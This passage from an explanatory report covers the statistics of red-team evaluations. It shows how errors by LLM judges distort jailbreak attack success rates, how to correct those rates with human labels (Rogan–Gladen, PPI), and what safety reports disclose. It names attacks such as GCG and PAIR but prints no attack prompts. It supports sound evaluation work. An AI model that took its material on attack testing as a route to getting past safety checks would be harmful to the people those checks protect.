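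Schwinn and colleagues published *JudgeStressTest*, a set of 971 responses that at most one judge got right, for testing new judges. If these come from the balanced set of 2,746 responses used in the audit's main accuracy results, they make up 35% of it. If four judges with similar accuracy made errors independently, at most one would be right on about a quarter of the responses.

The audit probably overstates how often a panel fails in an ordinary test, because the StrongREJECT judge had already misclassified every harmless response in it, and similar judges were likely to make the same mistake. The audit does resemble a test in which a panel is used to confirm another judge's positives, and in such a test a unanimous vote would be weak evidence of a real success.

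Disagreement among the judges can still show where human labels are most useful. In the GCG test by Wan and colleagues, a person who read only the responses on which the judges split would have found 39 of the 48 successful attacks. The judges were unanimous on the other nine, so a tester also has to sample unanimous verdicts to find errors that the panel shares.

How much a panel adds depends on which judges are in it. On the general dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from different companies. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. These differences are small for sets of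 400 and 300 pairs and give no general rule for choosing a panel, so a tester would have to compare candidate panels on labelled responses from the test itself.

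## How can a score be corrected with human labels?

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can work backwards from the ASR to the true success rate. Solving the single-attempt equation for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. Subtracting the FPR removes the score that false positives alone would produce. Dividing by TPR − FPR (Youden's J) undoes the shrinkage that the judge's errors cause.

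The two error rates come from a calibration set, a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Calibration sets are usually small, so the corrected rate is often much less certain than the ASR it replaces.

### A worked correction

Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 responses, an ASR of 12%. In an earlier calibration set, the same judge flagged 85 of 100 real successes and 16 of 200 real failures, so its estimated TPR is 85% and its estimated FPR is 8%. The corrected rate is

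(0.12 − 0.08) / (0.85 − 0.08) = 0.04 / 0.77 = 0.052

More than half of the reported successes were therefore probably false. But the ASR, the TPR and the FPR are all estimates from samples. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainty in one formula. With *n* test responses, *m₁* labelled successes, *m₀* labelled failures and a corrected rate of *a*,

variance = [ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m₀* + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m₁*] / (TPR − FPR)²

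| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| FPR, estimated from 200 real failures | 75% |
| ASR, estimated from 1,000 responses | 24% |
| TPR, estimated from 100 real successes | 1% |

The standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from zero (after cutting off a small negative part) to about 10.5%, so the test can't distinguish a target that almost never fails from one that fails a tenth of the time.

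The FPR matters most because about 95% of the responses are failures. The corrected rate would be 7.6% if the real FPR were 6%, and 2.7% if it were 10%. Changing the TPR to 80% or 90% would move the corrected rate only to 5.6% or 4.9%. Running the test on an unlimited number of responses would reduce the standard error only from 2.7 to 2.4 points, but labelling 600 real failures instead of 200 would reduce it to 1.9.

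Lee and colleagues adjust the interval for small calibration sets, partly by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the counts used to calculate each error rate. In this example, the adjusted interval runs from zero to 10.2%. In their simulated tests, with 1,000 responses and 200 calibration labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

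The method was also tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The intervals contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials, but their average width was 18 to 27 points, depending on the model.

### When the formula becomes unstable

Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the numerator. A one-point error in the ASR becomes a 1.25-point error in the corrected rate if J is 0.8, and a 10-point error if J is 0.1.

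Fiedler reports a case of this kind from the biology exam questions discussed earlier, where Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3's answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%. The corrected estimate was 57.5%, with an interval from 0% to 100%, which was further from the true value than the uncorrected score of 69.9%. Fiedler also cites Matthias Greiner, who showed in 2003 that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected one.

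The formula can also give impossible values. If the ASR in the worked example had been 7%, below the estimated FPR, the corrected rate would have been −1.3%. Testers report such a result as zero, but it does not show that the attack never works, because the upper end of the interval would still be about 4%.

### Which responses should people label?

For a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of real failures to real successes of about

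((1 − ASR) / ASR) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

In the worked example, the ratio is 5.4, so a tester with 300 labels would label about 253 failures and 47 successes. This would lower the standard error from 2.7 to 2.5 points. Because the error rates are unknown at the start, the tester first labels about ten responses of each kind and uses the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. The ratio is an approximation for judges that make few errors. The full variance formula would assign about 280 of the 300 labels to failures, but the gain over 253 is negligible.

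Using their formulas for a safety test requires translating them, because their positive class is "correct". If "correct" means a safe response, the sensitivity is 1 − FPR, the specificity is the TPR, and the score to be corrected is 1 − ASR. The worked example then gives 94.8% safe responses, which matches the 5.2% above. Translating the score but not the error rates would give 104%.

A tester can follow the recommended ratio only if they already have enough responses with known true labels. At a true rate of 5.2%, someone would have to read about 1,900 random responses to find 100 real successes, so calibration sets often come from earlier tests, where attacks may have worked more often.

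If people have to label new responses anyway, a tester could also ignore the judge and report the human labels. With 300 random responses and a true rate of 5.2%, the standard error would be 1.3 points, half that of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming the same number of labels and an unlimited supply of judged responses. For a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures, their condition gives these ranges:

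| Judge's accuracy on both kinds | True rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

Tests of well-defended targets often have true rates below these ranges. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to make the correction more precise there, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The comparison assumes that both methods need new labels. If an existing calibration set fits the new test, the correction needs none.

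### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the judge's average error directly. People label a random sample of the test responses, and the tester subtracts the human success rate on that sample from the judge's. The difference is the judge's bias, which the tester then subtracts from the ASR on the remaining responses:

corrected rate = ASR − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

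If the judge flags 36 of 300 sampled responses as successes and people count 16 in the same sample, the judge's rate is 6.7 percentage points too high. Subtracting this error from an ASR of 12% on the other responses gives 5.3%. The method doesn't need separate estimates of the TPR and FPR.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate when both use the same large random sample. They also study a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the human rate and gives the judge a weight, λ:

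corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (ASR on the other responses − judge's rate on the sample)

The estimate ignores the judge when λ is zero and is ordinary PPI when λ is one. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. With that value, PPI++ has the lowest possible variance for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples.

The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the worked example, with 300 randomly chosen responses labelled by people and 1,000 others judged only by the model.

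| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 points |
| PPI | 1.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points |
| PPI++, with λ at 0.28 | 1.1 points |

Ordinary PPI does worse than using the human labels alone because the judge makes more errors than there are successful attacks. PPI++ gives the judge little weight and does slightly better than the human labels alone.

PPI requires the labelled responses to be a random sample from the test. Suppose the tester instead used the earlier calibration set of 300 responses, of which people labelled 100 as successes and the judge flagged 101. The measured bias would be only 0.3 percentage points, so PPI would correct the 12% score to 11.7%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5.2%.

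Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula for this reason. It still works when the share of successes differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction between correction methods that model the judge's error rates and those that treat its verdicts only as a helpful signal.

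| Method | What must hold | Human labels for a new target |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's TPR and FPR are the same on the calibration set and the test | None if the old rates apply, but checking them takes some |
| PPI and PPI++ | The labelled responses are a random sample of the test | A new sample |
| Human labels alone | The labelled responses are a random sample of the test | A new sample |

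### Testing against a threshold

A developer may need to know only whether the true rate is below some limit, such as 10%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the target fails too often, and certifies the target only if the ASR is low enough to make that assumption implausible.

The test converts the limit into the ASR that the judge would report at that true rate. For a limit of 10% and the judge in the worked example, this is

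0.08 + 0.77 × 0.10 = 15.7%

It then lowers this value to allow for chance in the test and in the two estimated error rates. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of certifying an unsafe target, the cutoff becomes

15.7% − 1.645 × 2.1% ≈ 12.2%

The ASR of 12% is just below the cutoff, so the target passes. It would fail with a limit of 9%. The two-sided interval for the same data reached 10.5%, but this test uses only a one-sided upper bound, which is about 9.7%.

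A tester who ignored the uncertainty in the error rates would set the cutoff at 13.8% and certify unsafe targets too often. Feng and colleagues say their method controls this risk in finite samples, but their theorem allows the risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks only as the numbers of judged and labelled responses grow. They warn that their approximation may be poor when there are very few labels or when failures are rare, as is common in safety tests, and suggest exact methods for those cases.

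Feng and colleagues tested the method on two toxicity datasets and on SafeRLHF, a set of answers with human safety labels. When the judge was accurate, the method was better at identifying safe models than a test based on human labels alone, but not when the judge was poor. Tests based on PPI usually did better than the method. None of these tests did as well as a version of the method that used the judge's exact error rates. In the worked example, knowing those rates would cut the standard error from 2.7 to 1.3 points.

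In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) describe a method that guarantees a limit on the share of a judge's accepted verdicts that are wrong. The judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold, and otherwise searches the web for evidence or leaves the case for a person. They tested the method on factual questions, not safety, and it does not correct a success rate. As with plain accuracy, a judge could keep this error rate low while missing every success in a test where successes are rare.

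### Reading only the flagged responses

People often label only the responses that the judge flagged, which gives the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied the ASR by this precision. With one response per request, the result is TPR × *a*, which leaves out the successes that the judge missed. In the worked example, about 44 of the 120 flagged responses would be real successes, so the precision is 37% and the scaled rate is 4.4%. The true rate is 0.8 points higher because it includes the missed successes.

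If the human labels are right, the scaled rate of 4.4% is a useful lower estimate of the true rate. Dividing it by the TPR of 85% gives 5.2%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen formula, but with a standard error of about 0.8 points instead of 2.7. The error is smaller because reading the 120 flagged responses replaces the old estimate of the FPR, which was the main source of uncertainty. This correction still depends on the TPR from the earlier calibration set.

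To estimate missed successes without an old TPR, people have to read some of the unflagged responses. Suppose they label all 120 flagged responses and a random 180 of the 880 unflagged ones. The estimate is the number of real successes among the flagged responses, plus 880 times the success rate in the unflagged sample, all divided by 1,000. Its standard error would be about 0.9 points, lower than that of any method in the earlier comparison for the same 300 labels.

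The weak point is that the sample of 180 unflagged responses would contain only one or two missed successes on average, and sometimes none. Even if it contained none, the success rate among all unflagged responses could still be as high as 1.7%, which would add up to 1.5 points to the overall rate.

### How sampling limits the estimates

The way a tester chooses responses for labelling determines which rates the labels can estimate.

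| Responses that people label | What the labels can estimate |
|---|---|
| Only flagged responses | Precision and a lower estimate of the true rate |
| A random sample of the test | True rate, TPR, FPR and precision |
| Set numbers of flagged and unflagged responses | The same rates, after weighting |
| Set numbers of known successes and failures | TPR and FPR only |
| Only responses that another judge flagged | Rates within that group only |

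The weighting is easy to leave out, and doing so distorts the estimated TPR and FPR. Suppose a judge flags 12% of responses, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They find 37 successes among the flagged responses and one among the unflagged. Without weighting, these counts give a TPR of 97% (37 of 38 successes flagged) and an FPR of 39% (63 of 162 failures flagged).

Both figures are wrong because flagged responses are heavily overrepresented in the sample. In the full test, flagged successes make up 0.12 × 37% = 4.4% of all responses, and missed successes make up 0.88 × 1% = 0.9%. The TPR is therefore 4.4 / (4.4 + 0.9), or about 83%. The same weighting gives an FPR of 8%. Using the unweighted rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative corrected rate.

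### Sharing one calibration set between models

With the Rogan–Gladen formula, a tester can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from labelled responses from one target and reuse them for the next. This saves labelling, but it can make a comparison between targets less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected.

The two targets discussed earlier had true rates of 4% and 2%, but their ASRs of 8.4% and 9.6% ranked them in the wrong order because the judge's FPR was 5% on the first and 8% on the second. If the tester calibrates the judge on the first target only and applies that correction to both, the corrected rates are 4.0% and 5.5%. The first is right, but the second is nearly three times the true rate, and the second target wrongly appears worse than the first by an even wider margin than before.

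Fiedler derives the general result. When error rates from target B correct the score of target A, the corrected rate for A is too high by

[*a* × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − *a*) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)] / J_B

where *a* is A's true rate. At low success rates, the difference in FPR matters most, and a small J magnifies it.

Fiedler tested this on the exam questions where two judges had ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5, using a third of the questions for calibration. In the shared version, only Qwen's answers had calibration labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 were a new one with no budget for labelling. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mistral Large was the judge.

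| Method | Biology: true gap +4.8 | Maths: true gap +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

The shared correction greatly widened the gap behind the false ranking in both subjects. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the FPR, leaving the uncorrected gap divided by J. In biology, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the gap grew from −12.7 to about −33.

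Separate calibration removed the confident error, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for biology was then too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. It ranked them correctly in biology but overstated the gap, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler concludes that every estimate is doubtful when J is this low. PPI++ also needs separate labels, because with a shared calibration set it reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

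A tester can check whether the judge's error rates differ between targets by labelling some responses from each. This requires some of the labelling that a shared correction was meant to avoid, and it can still miss differences that matter. In maths, the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, but the shared correction still gave a false lead of 8.9 points.

Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for cases where an observable feature, such as response length, affects the judge. The tester estimates the error rates separately for short and long responses, corrects each group and averages the results. Each group needs its own labels, and the method helps only if the tester has identified the feature that affects the judge.

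### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods estimate the rate that the human labellers would report. If the labellers make mistakes, the corrected rate includes them.

Random mistakes in human labels have a large effect when successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 5.2%, and people mislabel 5% of successes and 5% of failures. Correctly labeled successes make up 4.94% of all responses, and failures mislabeled as successes make up another 4.74%. The success rate based on these labels is about 9.7%, nearly twice the true rate.

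The labellers' mistakes also distort the judge's measured error rates. Almost half of the responses that people labelled as successes are really failures, and the judge correctly rejects most of those. If its errors are independent of people's, its TPR appears to be 47% instead of 85%, while its FPR hardly changes. The Rogan–Gladen formula then turns the ASR of 12% into 9.7%, which is the share of responses that people labelled as successes. A larger calibration set would narrow the interval around 9.7% but would not remove the error caused by the labels.

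In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers and paid labellers agreed 95% of the time, which shows that mistakes of this size are plausible on hard cases. The 5% disagreement is not itself an error rate, though, and ordinary refusals should be easier to label than those responses. Having a second person check every response labelled as a success removes most of this inflation, and it takes little time when there are few of them. Finding successes that people missed requires rechecking the much larger group labelled as failures.

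The judge model and the human labelers may make the same mistakes, for example by accepting a convincing but false answer. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and the correction leaves those errors in the score.

Some disagreements have no right answer under the stated criterion. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If neither is true, they suggest that the quantity being estimated may need to be a distribution of human judgments. Feng and colleagues leave noisy human labels in subjective tasks, including safety, to future work.

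### Correcting any-of-*k* rates

The Rogan–Gladen formula does not work if a tester combines an any-of-*k* rate with error rates for single responses. Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer, the judge has an FPR of 8%, and each request gets ten independent responses. The judge will flag at least one response for 57% of requests. Putting 57% into the formula with the single-response TPR and FPR gives a corrected rate of 63%, although the true rate is zero.

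A corrected single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate the any-of-*k* rate, which also depends on how successes are spread across requests. For example, a corrected single-attempt rate of 5.2% is compatible with any-of-10 rates from 5.2% to 41%.

A valid correction has to use the whole request as its unit. People take a random sample of requests, read the ten responses to each, and decide whether any of them is a real success. The tester compares their verdict with the judge's verdict on the same request, and can then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula or PPI to these request-level labels. The error rates apply only to tests with the same number of attempts per request. Labelling also takes up to ten times as much reading as labelling single responses, although people can stop at the first real success.

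The Rogan–Gladen version also becomes less stable as attempts increase. With ten independent responses and an FPR of 8% on each, the request-level FPR is 57%, so J is at most 0.43. With 50 responses, the request-level FPR is over 98% and J is below 0.02. The judge then flags nearly every request whether or not the target failed, so the any-of-50 rate has to come from the human labels.

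## What should a safety report disclose, and what do evaluators disclose now?

Readers can correct a published success rate only if the testers say how they measured it and how often the judge was wrong. Three papers list what testers should disclose. Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for tests that compare success rates. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole test, from the request set to the judge. Fiedler's seven-item checklist, published in May 2026, covers language-model judges in general, not just those used in red teaming.

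### A worked example

Suppose a developer compares model A with its successor, model B. An attacker model attacks both with the same 1,000 requests, and the judge flags 120 of A's responses and 90 of B's. To follow all three lists, the developer would publish something like this:

| Item | What the developer discloses | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The response gives usable help with the original request; an offer to help does not count | Chouldechova and colleagues |
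| Request set | 1,000 requests in ten harm categories, after two people removed those that the developer's policy allows | Chouldechova and colleagues; Beyer and colleagues |
| Attacker and budget | Model version; five rounds of rewriting per request on both targets, then one final prompt | Beyer and colleagues |
| Target settings | The system message and temperature that users get; full-length responses | Beyer and colleagues |
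| Judge | Model version, full prompt and cutoff, plus the rates from a second judge | Beyer and colleagues |
| Attempts per request | One judged response, so the rates are single-attempt rates | Chouldechova and colleagues; Beyer and colleagues |
| Human-checked sample | Every flagged response, and 200 random unflagged responses from each target | Beyer and colleagues; Fiedler |
| Judge's error rates | A: TPR 84%, FPR 7.9%. B: TPR 87%, FPR 3.2%. All with intervals | Chouldechova and colleagues; Fiedler |
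| Repeated runs | Five runs; the ASR ranged from 11.1% to 12.9% for A and from 8.2% to 9.7% for B | Beyer and colleagues, in part |
| Success rates | ASR: A 12.0%, B 9.0%. Corrected: A 5.4% (3.6% to 7.1%), B 6.9% (5.0% to 8.8%) | Fiedler |
| What the intervals include | Chance in the requests, attacker, target and labelled sample; not labelling mistakes or a different attacker | Beyer and colleagues; Fiedler |

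The corrected rates come from the human labels. People confirmed 45 of A's 120 flagged responses and 60 of B's 90. They also found two successes in each sample of 200 unflagged responses, which suggests that the judge missed about nine successes on each model.

A developer who published only the ASRs would have claimed that B was safer, and the 3-point gap is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.03). After the human check, B's estimated rate is 1.5 points higher than A's, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.1 to +4.1 points. (This interval treats the two sets of results as independent. Both models received the same requests, so the paired analysis Fiedler recommends would probably give a narrower interval.) The data support neither ranking. The last item on Fiedler's checklist is to weaken the claim when checks on the judge reveal problems, and here the developer should drop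 the claim that B is safer.

The example also shows why the lists work better together. Fiedler asks testers to report the difference in Youden's J between targets. J is 0.76 for A and 0.84 for B, but the interval for the difference easily includes zero because the TPRs depend on so few missed successes. The FPR is more than twice as high on A, and only the separate error rates that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for reveal this problem.

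None of the three lists includes rerunning the attacker or counting its refusals, although both can change a score considerably. Beyer and colleagues suggest sampling several responses from the target, which covers only part of the variation between runs. They also ask researchers who test a defence to report how often the model refuses harmless requests; without that figure, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

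Testers should also say whether they chose the judge and its prompt before seeing the results. In a study of research that uses language models to label data, cited by Messing, Baumann and colleagues could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing a suitable model and prompt.

Many problems can't be fixed after a test unless the testers saved every prompt, response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data saved from earlier studies were not detailed enough.

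### Official guidance

Government bodies have started to publish guidance on automated tests, but little of it deals with red teaming. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft voluntary practices, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyse and report results. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

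*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The network tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and record every change to a scoring guide made after seeing early outputs. The paper explicitly excludes red-team testing, though all three practices would be suitable there too.

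The Network recommends using the same criteria and graders for every model, so that evaluators compare the outputs and not the grading. The developer in the worked example did this, and the judge still overstated A's success rate by 6.6 points and B's by 2.1. A shared judge is necessary for a fair comparison, but the tester also has to check that its error rates are similar across models.

NIST's report AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, deals with what an interval means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's summary from February 2026, distinguishes two quantities:

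- Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test.
- Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also applies to success rates. A developer checking whether an update fixed the failures on a fixed list of requests needs the benchmark rate. A claim about how the model handles harmful requests in general requires the generalized rate, which has a wider interval because the requests themselves are a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

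NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability from all the results together. It often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it relies on more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

The model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. Language models averaged about 83% both on questions about tables of data and on questions about logical arguments. Their scores were more consistent on each table question but varied more from one table question to the next. Two harm categories with the same success rate could differ in the same way. More runs of each request would help a tester measure the category with inconsistent results, while the other category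 would need more requests.

The three benchmarks have answer keys, so NIST's intervals don't have to account for a judge's mistakes. A safety tester who applied the same statistical model to a judge's verdicts would get a precise estimate of how often the judge flags responses. The interval would cover the true success rate only if the tester also included the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, as Lee and colleagues do.

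### What researchers and benchmark bodies publish

Published jailbreak research discloses much less than the worked example. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their code. Researchers seldom check the judge separately on each target, and publish such checks even less often. According to Beyer and colleagues, some papers omit their judging method, and few include any measure of uncertainty. One exception is Guan and colleagues' comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included both a measure of uncertainty and human review.

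Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which compare general answers, publish intervals that cover the choice of test items. None of the ten benchmarks measures how much the score depends on the prompt's wording or the temperature. In Messing's own analyses of safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for variation from the judge, the prompt and other choices, so the ordinary intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been.

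MLCommons publishes a good deal about how its AILuminate benchmark works. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports 24,000 test prompts per language, half public and half private. The technical paper for version 1.0 lists uncertainty in the evaluator as a limitation. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes that evaluator as a tuned group of open safety models that judges responses with "acceptable accuracy". It also explains that the benchmark grades a system by comparing its number of violations with the numbers for reference models.

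A reader can infer from "acceptable" that the evaluator passed some standard, but would need the evaluator's TPR and FPR to correct a grade. Outsiders would find it hard to measure those rates because, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, official tests use confidential prompts and a private evaluator. Developers can try the private evaluator on 12,000 practice prompts, but they can't publish the results. MLCommons hides the official prompts so that developers can't tune their systems to them, but publishing the evaluator's error rates on each system would not reveal any prompts.

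AILuminate also shows why a report should state the judge's version with each score. Messing notes that MLCommons replaced the group of models in version 1.2 with a single evaluator, which it trained itself and which always gives the same verdict on the same response. Such a change can shift scores even if no system has changed. Suppose a benchmark replaces a judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 8% by one with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4%. The score of a target with a true success rate of 5.2% would fall from 12.0% to 8.5%, which readers could mistake for an improvement in safety.

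Two newer projects disclose more. MLCommons published overall error rates for the evaluator in its separate jailbreak benchmark. The AI Security Leaderboard published its judge's error rates for each target, which is close to what Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

Messing's survey does not cover the system cards that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish with new models, or the reports of the UK AI Security Institute. When a report omits the judge's error rate, readers can't check the score, but someone may still have measured the judge. MLCommons must have measured its evaluator in some way before calling its accuracy acceptable. Guan and colleagues had larger internal tests that supported their findings, although the public results alone were inconclusive.

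### Keeping only the requests that judges handle well

A tester could drop the requests on which a judge errs most, instead of measuring its errors on every kind of request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers ReliableBench, a set of 41 of the audit's 100 harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues ranked the requests by the judges' average accuracy and added them one at a time, starting with those judged most accurately. Average accuracy was 70% on the first 41. For all 100, the preprint gives both 57% and 53%.

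Adding requests in order from best to worst always lowers the average, so the steady fall in accuracy is not evidence that the method works. If every request counts equally, the figures also imply that the judges' average accuracy on the other 59 requests was about 48% with the 57% starting figure, or 41% with the 53% one.

Even 70% accuracy is low, because a judge that was right on 70% of successful attacks and 70% of failed ones would turn a true success rate of 5% into a reported rate of 32%. Judges would be more accurate on an ordinary test, which includes many plain refusals that the audit mostly left out.

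The main objection is that the set omits the harms that are hardest to judge. Suppose a target gives harmful answers to 2% of the 41 easy requests and 20% of the 59 hard ones. Its true rate over all 100 requests is 12.6%, but a test on only the easy ones would give 2%, even with a perfect judge. A developer could also improve its score by fixing only the failures that judges detect.

Schwinn and colleagues see a similar danger in existing tests. They found that accuracy varied between categories of harm, and they warn that evaluations may favour harms that are easy to classify and overlook subtler ones. Propaganda, they say, may be harder to detect than explicit violence. ReliableBench would strengthen this bias if most of the requests it leaves out involve subtler harms.

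The set is still useful for quick comparisons between attacks, where a tester wants as little judge error as possible and makes no claim about overall safety. For a safety score, a tester could have the judge grade the responses to the easy requests and have people grade the responses to the hard ones. With one response per request, people would read 59 responses for each target.

### Cost, large effects and proofs of failure

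Strict reporting requirements add to the cost of red teaming, which is already expensive. Beyer and colleagues calculate that PAIR can need up to 60 responses from the target and 60 from the attacker for each request. They concede that larger request sets would raise costs and make it harder for small academic groups to take part. They respond that small, inconsistent tests shift the expense to other researchers, who have to rerun every earlier method on their own requests to make a fair comparison. They propose that each benchmark include a small fixed set for development and a full set for main claims, although they worry that researchers would treat results on the small set as sufficient.

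Checking the judge costs much less than running the attack. Souly and colleagues paid about $1.84 per labelled response. At that price, the 610 labels in the worked example would cost about $1,100. Specialists in weapons or computer security would charge far more.

For new attacks and defences, Beyer and colleagues ask for only about 100 manually checked examples. If all 100 were flagged responses from model A, we could estimate the judge's precision on that model to within about 10 points, but we couldn't estimate how many successes it missed. If all 100 were unflagged responses and none was a real success, the success rate among unflagged responses could be as high as 3%. For model A, that would be 26 missed successes, compared with 45 confirmed ones. Checking 100 responses can therefore show that a judge fails badly on a new attack, but the sample is too small to correct the judge's results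 precisely.

Outside researchers may be unable to repeat a test even when they can afford it. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their audit partly because sending harmful requests to them often led to account suspensions. In such cases, readers depend more on what the developer discloses.

Small tests are enough when the effect is large. Beyer and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who convincingly showed very high attack success rates with only 50 requests. Suppose 45 of 50 requests succeed with an attack and 5 succeed without it. The 95% intervals are 78% to 97% and 3% to 22%, so chance can't explain the gap. Judge error still could, if the attack produced a lot of convincing nonsense that the judge counted as success. If a person read 20 random flagged responses and all were real successes, they could be 95% confident that the judge's precision was at least 86%.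 The success rate with the attack would then be far above the rate without it, and a full calibration set would add little. The same 50 requests would be far too few to show that one defence is three percentage points better than another.

Some red teaming aims to show that a system can fail in a certain way, or to uncover a problem nobody had thought of, rather than to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such tests, which serve as existence proofs. A tester who wants to prove only that model A can give harmful help needs one response that people have confirmed, along with the success criterion and the target's settings. The judge's FPR doesn't matter because a person has read the response, and any successes the judge misses only make the search longer.

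The exemption ends when someone uses the result as a measurement. If one team finds 12 confirmed failures in model A and another finds 3 in model B, the counts don't show that B is safer, because the first team may have searched for a month and the second for an afternoon.
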